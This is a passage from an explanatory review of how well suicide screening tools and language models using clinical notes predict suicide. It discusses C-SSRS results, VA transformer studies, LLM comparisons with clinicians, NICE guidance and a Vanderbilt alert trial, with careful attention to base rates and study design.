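The answers were somewhat better at identifying people who died soon afterwards, but with 13 deaths the one-week AUROC could plausibly be from 0.58 to 0.86. A fifth of the patients also lacked a rating on at least one part of the screener, which the team estimated statistically.

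Among the 3,776 patients with a recorded level of 3 or above, 7 died by suicide within a week (about 1 in 540) and 37 within a year (about 1 in 100). Bjureberg and colleagues calculate that even with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity, only 1.3 percent of flagged patients would have died within a week.

The scale's distributors describe the same results very differently. Columbia University's *Columbia Screen Robustly Predicts Death by Suicide in Swedish ER’s* emphasizes that patients above the cut-off had two to almost four times the odds of dying by suicide. The odds ratios are correct, but these patients' absolute risk was still small because the baseline risk is very low. The page also refers to 67 patients who died, which appears to be the sum of the deaths above the cut-off in the three periods (7, 16 and 44). That sum counts some people more than once.

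Results were worse in a general emergency department. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) covered 92,643 adults, 11 of whom died by suicide within a month. The screener had identified 2 of the 11, a sensitivity of 0.18, and its specificity was 0.99. With so few deaths, the true sensitivity could be as high as 0.41, but probably not much higher. Most of those who died had screened negative and received no psychiatric care during the visit. Sensitivity was higher, at 0.53, for return visits because of self-harm.

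The intensity items in the full interview don't help much with prediction either when nearly everyone tested is already at high risk. In *Short term risk of non-fatal and fatal suicidal behaviours*, Lindh, Waern and colleagues (2018) followed 804 Swedish adults who came to psychiatric emergency services after harming themselves. They tested how well different cut-offs on the total intensity score predicted a suicide attempt, fatal or not, within six months. These are four of the five cut-offs they report.

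| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 82% | 34% | 116 |
| 17.5 | 65% | 49% | 114 |
| 18.5 | 59% | 57% | 116 |
| 19.5 | 47% | 68% | 115 |

Flagging patients at random would give a sensitivity and specificity that add up to 100, whatever share of patients was flagged. Here the sum hardly changes from row to row, so moving the cut-off only trades missed cases for false alarms. A cut-off of 15.5 would flag most patients who later attempted suicide, but also two-thirds of those who did not.

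### Notes from veterans who died by suicide

The largest direct test of transformers on this problem used records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, started with all 4,584 patients who used VA care and died by suicide in 2017 or 2018. They matched each one with up to five controls who were alive on the date of the death, 22,657 in all. Each control came from the same VA facility as the patient who died and had the same percentile on REACH-VET, the model the VA already uses to estimate suicide risk from coded data.

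The team divided patients into three risk tiers, with the top 1 percent of REACH-VET scores as the high tier and the bottom three-quarters as the low tier. For each tier, they used notes from the 30, 90 or 270 days before the death (or the same date for controls). They removed notes from the final six days because those notes might describe the fatal act or the crisis around it.

The team used BioClinicalBERT, Clinical-Longformer and Clinical-BigBird to turn the notes into vectors, without fine-tuning any of these encoders. They averaged all the token vectors in each note to get 768 numbers, and a classifier built from decision trees turned those numbers into a probability of suicide. A patient's score was the average over all their notes. For comparison, the team trained the same kind of classifier on word counts. They also added 61 coded variables, such as diagnoses, medication and age,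 to each version.

The table gives AUROCs for the shortest and longest periods, using whichever encoder did best.

| Risk tier, days of notes | Encoder | Word counts | Encoder and coded data | Word counts and coded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 30 | 0.644 | 0.629 | 0.669 | 0.687 |
| Low, 270 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.710 |
| Moderate, 30 | 0.593 | 0.546 | 0.698 | 0.689 |
| Moderate, 270 | 0.624 | 0.596 | 0.683 | 0.675 |
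| High, 30 | 0.611 | 0.604 | 0.748 | 0.751 |
| High, 270 | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.678 | 0.650 |

The abstract gives 0.644 as the best AUROC from text and 0.748 as the AUROC after adding coded data. The first figure is from the low-risk tier and the second from the high-risk tier, so the 0.10 difference between them is not the gain from adding coded data. In the low-risk tier, coded data raised the same encoder's AUROC from 0.644 to 0.669. In the high-risk tier, AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.748.

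The team did not test the coded data alone, so it is hard to tell how much the notes contributed to the combined models. In the high-risk tier, a model using 270 days of notes alone barely did better than chance, so most of the combined score there probably came from the coded data.

The advantage of transformers over word counts is also small. Levy and colleagues report that encoders did better in seven of the nine combinations of tier and period, but this compares the best of three encoders with a single alternative. On text alone, Clinical-BigBird, the strongest encoder overall, did better than word counts in five combinations, the same in one and worse in three. Many of the differences are smaller than their standard errors. *Using natural language processing to develop risk-tier specific suicide prediction models* (2024) describes an earlier text model for the same deaths, which had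 an AUROC of 0.621 in the high-risk tier. This is about the same as the best encoder, but the earlier model used a less strict rule for excluding late notes.

Averaging the notes' probabilities may have worsened the encoders' results. Suppose nine routine notes each get a probability of 0.2 and one note about a suicide plan gets 0.9. The patient's average is 0.27, not much higher than the 0.2 for a patient with ten routine notes. Over 270 days, a veteran can accumulate dozens of notes about refills and wound care. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores the order of the notes and that many of them are irrelevant. Fine-tuning, or a retriever like ScANER's, might give better results.

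### Why matching lowers the AUROC

The veterans' scores are lower than the AUROCs above 0.9 common in detection studies, partly because of the choice of controls. Suppose a past suicide attempt is on record for 60 percent of people who die by suicide and 5 percent of everyone else. A model that uses only this fact ranks a random case above a random non-case 57 percent of the time (0.60 × 0.95) and ties them 41 percent of the time. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.775.

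Suppose the researchers choose controls so that 60 percent of them also have a past attempt on record. The same model would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because past attempts would be equally common in both groups, even though it would still identify people with a past attempt as well as before.

The VA matching works in much the same way. The factors already included in REACH-VET, such as earlier attempts and use of mental health care, are about equally common among cases and controls, so a note that mentions a past attempt gives the model little new information. The AUROC of 0.644 measures how well the text distinguishes cases from controls who have the same predicted risk of death under REACH-VET. The figure would almost certainly be higher with randomly chosen veterans as controls, but it would not show whether the notes add anything to REACH-VET.

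Matching on the REACH-VET score does not remove all the predictive information in coded data, because the score combines its variables into one number. Two veterans can have the same percentile for different reasons, and a new model can use those differences. For example, women made up 3.6 percent of the cases and 6.9 percent of the controls.

The design also makes suicide far more common in the sample, at about one patient in six, than in practice, so precision calculated on these patients would not apply to a real clinic.

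### Discharge summaries and intake forms

Generative models have had similar results. McCoy and Perlis (2025), in *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk*, used discharge summaries from medical and surgical wards at two Massachusetts hospitals. Of 458,053 adults, 1,995 later died by suicide or accident. They included accidents because coroners may record some suicides as accidents. They matched each patient who died with five others on characteristics including age, sex, insurance and physical illness, which again makes the task harder.

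McCoy and Perlis prompted the model to act as a psychiatrist, gave it a list of risk and protective factors, and asked it to rate the risk of suicide in the next 12 months as a number between 0 and 1. They measured performance with the c-statistic, a version of the AUROC for outcomes that occur at different times.

| Model | c-statistic |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained to reason | 0.64 |
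| The same Llama without that training | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters | 0.62 |

The reasoning version, which wrote out its thinking before giving a number, ranked patients no better than the ordinary one. All three Llama models can run on a desktop computer, so a hospital can keep its notes in-house with little loss of accuracy. But McCoy and Perlis conclude that neither their model nor GPT-4o is accurate enough for clinical use. Newer models may do better, though a discharge summary from a surgical ward may contain little that bears on suicide years later.

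The comparison with human experts comes from Brightside, a US company that provides mental health care online. In *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction*, Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and six senior clinicians the few sentences each patient had written on joining about how they felt. The task was to predict whether the patient would report suicidal ideation with a plan. The sample had 140 patients who reported a plan on joining, 120 who first did so later, and 200 who never reported any ideation. In a second round, the researchers also gave the clinicians and the model information on whether the patient had ever attempted suicide.

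| | Plan at intake: sensitivity | Plan later: sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, text only | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, text only | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Clinicians, text and past attempt | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, text and past attempt | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Past attempt alone | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.93 |

(The abstract gives GPT-4's sensitivity for plans at intake as 0.59 when it knew about past attempts, but the counts in the article, 117 of 140, give 0.84.)

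Knowing about past attempts made the clinicians better on both measures. With this information, GPT-4 answered "yes" much more often, which raised its sensitivity but produced false alarms for about half of the patients without ideation. For later plans, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.25, compared with 1.26 for a rule that ignores the text and flags everyone with a past attempt.

Predicting later plans was also partly a detection task. Of the 120 patients who first reported a plan after joining, 86 had already reported suicidal thoughts on the intake questionnaire, an answer that neither GPT-4 nor the clinicians were given. That answer would have identified 72 percent of them with no false alarms, because Lee and colleagues chose comparison patients who had never reported such thoughts. The sample excluded patients who had suicidal thoughts but never a plan, who are the hardest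 to distinguish from those who later make one. Brightside funded the study and employed the whole team.

### Guiding care without predicting death

In 2011 guidance cited by Bjureberg and colleagues, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised against using risk scales to predict suicide. Its 2022 guideline on self-harm keeps this advice and adds that clinicians should not use such scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to decide who is offered treatment.

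A low rating can do harm if it leads staff to withhold care. *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide* cites the UK's national inquiry into suicide by mental health patients. Among patients who died and had a risk tool completed at their last contact, 83 percent had been rated as no or low risk. A service that reserved its help for high-risk patients would have offered nothing to most of these patients. The ratings could still be informative, because most patients get a low rating and staff may have prevented some deaths among those rated high.

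Supporters of screening reply that a scale can be useful without predicting who will die. Suicidal thoughts are distressing in themselves and a reason to offer treatment, and structured questions make staff more likely to ask about them. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* cites evidence that screening everyone in emergency departments nearly doubled the number of adults whose suicide risk staff detected. Bjureberg and colleagues, whose results show how weakly the screener predicts suicide, recommend it for starting a conversation and for decisions where false alarms do little harm, such as offering a fuller assessment, a safety plan or a follow-up call.

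If failing to act on a true case is k times as bad as acting on a false alarm, it makes sense to act when the probability of the outcome is above 1 / (1 + k). About 1 percent of the Stockholm patients at level 3 or above died by suicide within a year, so acting on that rating is justified if k is at least 99. That is easy to accept for a phone call, but much harder for compulsory admission, which takes away a patient's freedom and may damage their trust. The calculation also assumes that the action would save the patient. If a phone call prevented only one death in ten, the benefit of calling a patient who would otherwise die should be counted in k as a tenth of a life.

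The VA's screening program follows this approach, and the score alone never determines a patient's treatment. *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* describes how the record system reminds clinicians to give each patient the C-SSRS screener once a year. A patient who reports thinking about a method in the past month, or suicidal behavior in the past three months, must then have a full evaluation by a licensed clinician. *Mental health follow-up and treatment engagement following suicide risk screening* describes an earlier version, in which patients first answered the last item of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Only those who reported such thoughts went on to the C-SSRS, and the full evaluation had to take place the same day.

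Evidence that screening leads to better outcomes is harder to find. In Stockholm, staff admitted 51 percent of high-risk patients immediately, compared with 28 percent of low-risk patients. Among patients at level 3 or above, 24 of the 1,928 who were admitted died by suicide within a year, compared with 13 of the 1,848 who were not. Staff presumably admitted the patients they were most worried about, so the comparison can't show whether admission helped. Obegi argues that going straight to a risk assessment is part of the problem, and that clinicians should first ask what is causing the patient so much pain. The severity levels don't include that information.

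### Vanderbilt's model and its alerts

Vanderbilt University Medical Center has taken a prediction model further into routine care than most. The model, which is not a transformer, estimates the risk of a suicide attempt from coded data such as diagnoses, medication and earlier visits, rather than from the text of the notes. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* tested the model together with patients' answers to the C-SSRS screener, and the combination predicted later suicidal thoughts and attempts better than either alone. This is plausible because the record covers years of history, while the answers cover how the patient feels now, if the patient is willing to say. *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes similar research on clinicians' assessments of 89,957 patients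 in the Boston area.

The Vanderbilt team then ran a randomized trial of alerts in neurology clinics, where staff don't routinely ask about suicide. It was published in 2025 as *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*. Such clinics are a sensible place to look for missed cases, since about 45 percent of people who die by suicide see a primary care clinician in the month before their death, but only 19 percent see a mental health specialist. When the model flagged a patient, the software either interrupted the neurologist with a pop-up or displayed the risk in a side panel.

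| Alert | Visits | Neurologist decided to screen |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 289 | 121 (42%) |
| Side panel | 307 | 12 (4%) |

Both alerts used the same model, but the pop-up led to decisions to screen ten times as often as the alert in the corner of the screen. A hospital that installs an accurate model but shows its output in a corner of the screen may therefore get almost no benefit. Even the pop-up led to screening in fewer than half of the visits, and clinicians who see many pop-ups learn to dismiss them. The trial measured decisions to screen and was far too small to show an effect on suicide attempts.

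### Cut-offs, workload and review

A model that detects ideation in notes would create the same workload problems. In the second row of the base-rate table, where 2 percent of 100,000 notes contain ideation, the model raises 11,600 flags. Checking them at ten minutes each takes about 1,930 hours, or a little over an hour per true case. In the last row, where the outcome is suicide, checking takes 37 hours per true case at the same rate, and ten minutes is far too short to assess whether someone will die by suicide.

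Raising the cut-off reduces the workload but misses more patients. The best cut-off depends on what happens after a flag. A low one is workable if a nurse checks the quoted sentence before anyone contacts the patient, but a hospital will probably need a higher one if the flag triggers a pop-up for a busy doctor. The hospital should choose the cut-off using its own ordinary notes, because the base rate in a research sample is usually much higher.

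Human review works better for detection than for prediction. A clinician who sees a flag for ideation can open the note, find the sentence that triggered it, and reject the flag if the sentence is about someone else, such as the patient's mother. A flag for future suicide can't be checked against a sentence this way, so the clinician has to assess the patient afresh. Review also doesn't help patients the model misses, because nobody looks at unflagged notes. To estimate how many patients are missed, a hospital would have to check a random sample of those notes regularly. Staff also need to know that a missing flag is not evidence that a patient is safe. Bjureberg and colleagues give a similar warning about the screener, telling clinicians never to dismiss as low risk a patient who voices concerns about suicide.

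Some text-based systems are already in use, including one mentioned by Lee and colleagues that detects crises in the chat messages patients send to their clinicians and passes them to a specialist team. They describe its performance as reliable, but it works on patients' messages rather than clinical notes, and good detection does not by itself show that patients benefit. None of the transformer studies of clinical notes described so far measured whether patients did better when clinicians received the model's output.

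Xiao, Walsh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Suicide Risk Models Are Ready—Our Health Systems Are Not* that the main obstacle is now the lack of shared infrastructure for evaluating, choosing and maintaining such models. Colin Walsh also led the Vanderbilt trial. The claim that the models are ready is hard to reconcile with the results for models that use notes, which McCoy and Perlis consider too weak for the clinic. It is easier to defend for models like Vanderbilt's, if "ready" means able to prompt a clinician to ask a question.

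A trial would have to be very large to detect an effect on suicide deaths. In the Stockholm department, where risk is high, 0.57 percent of patients died by suicide within a year. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction from that rate, a trial would need roughly 62,000 patients in each group. The two groups together would be more than six times the size of the Stockholm study. Trials of note-reading models are therefore more likely to measure attempts, follow-up appointments or, as at Vanderbilt, whether anyone asked the patient about suicide.
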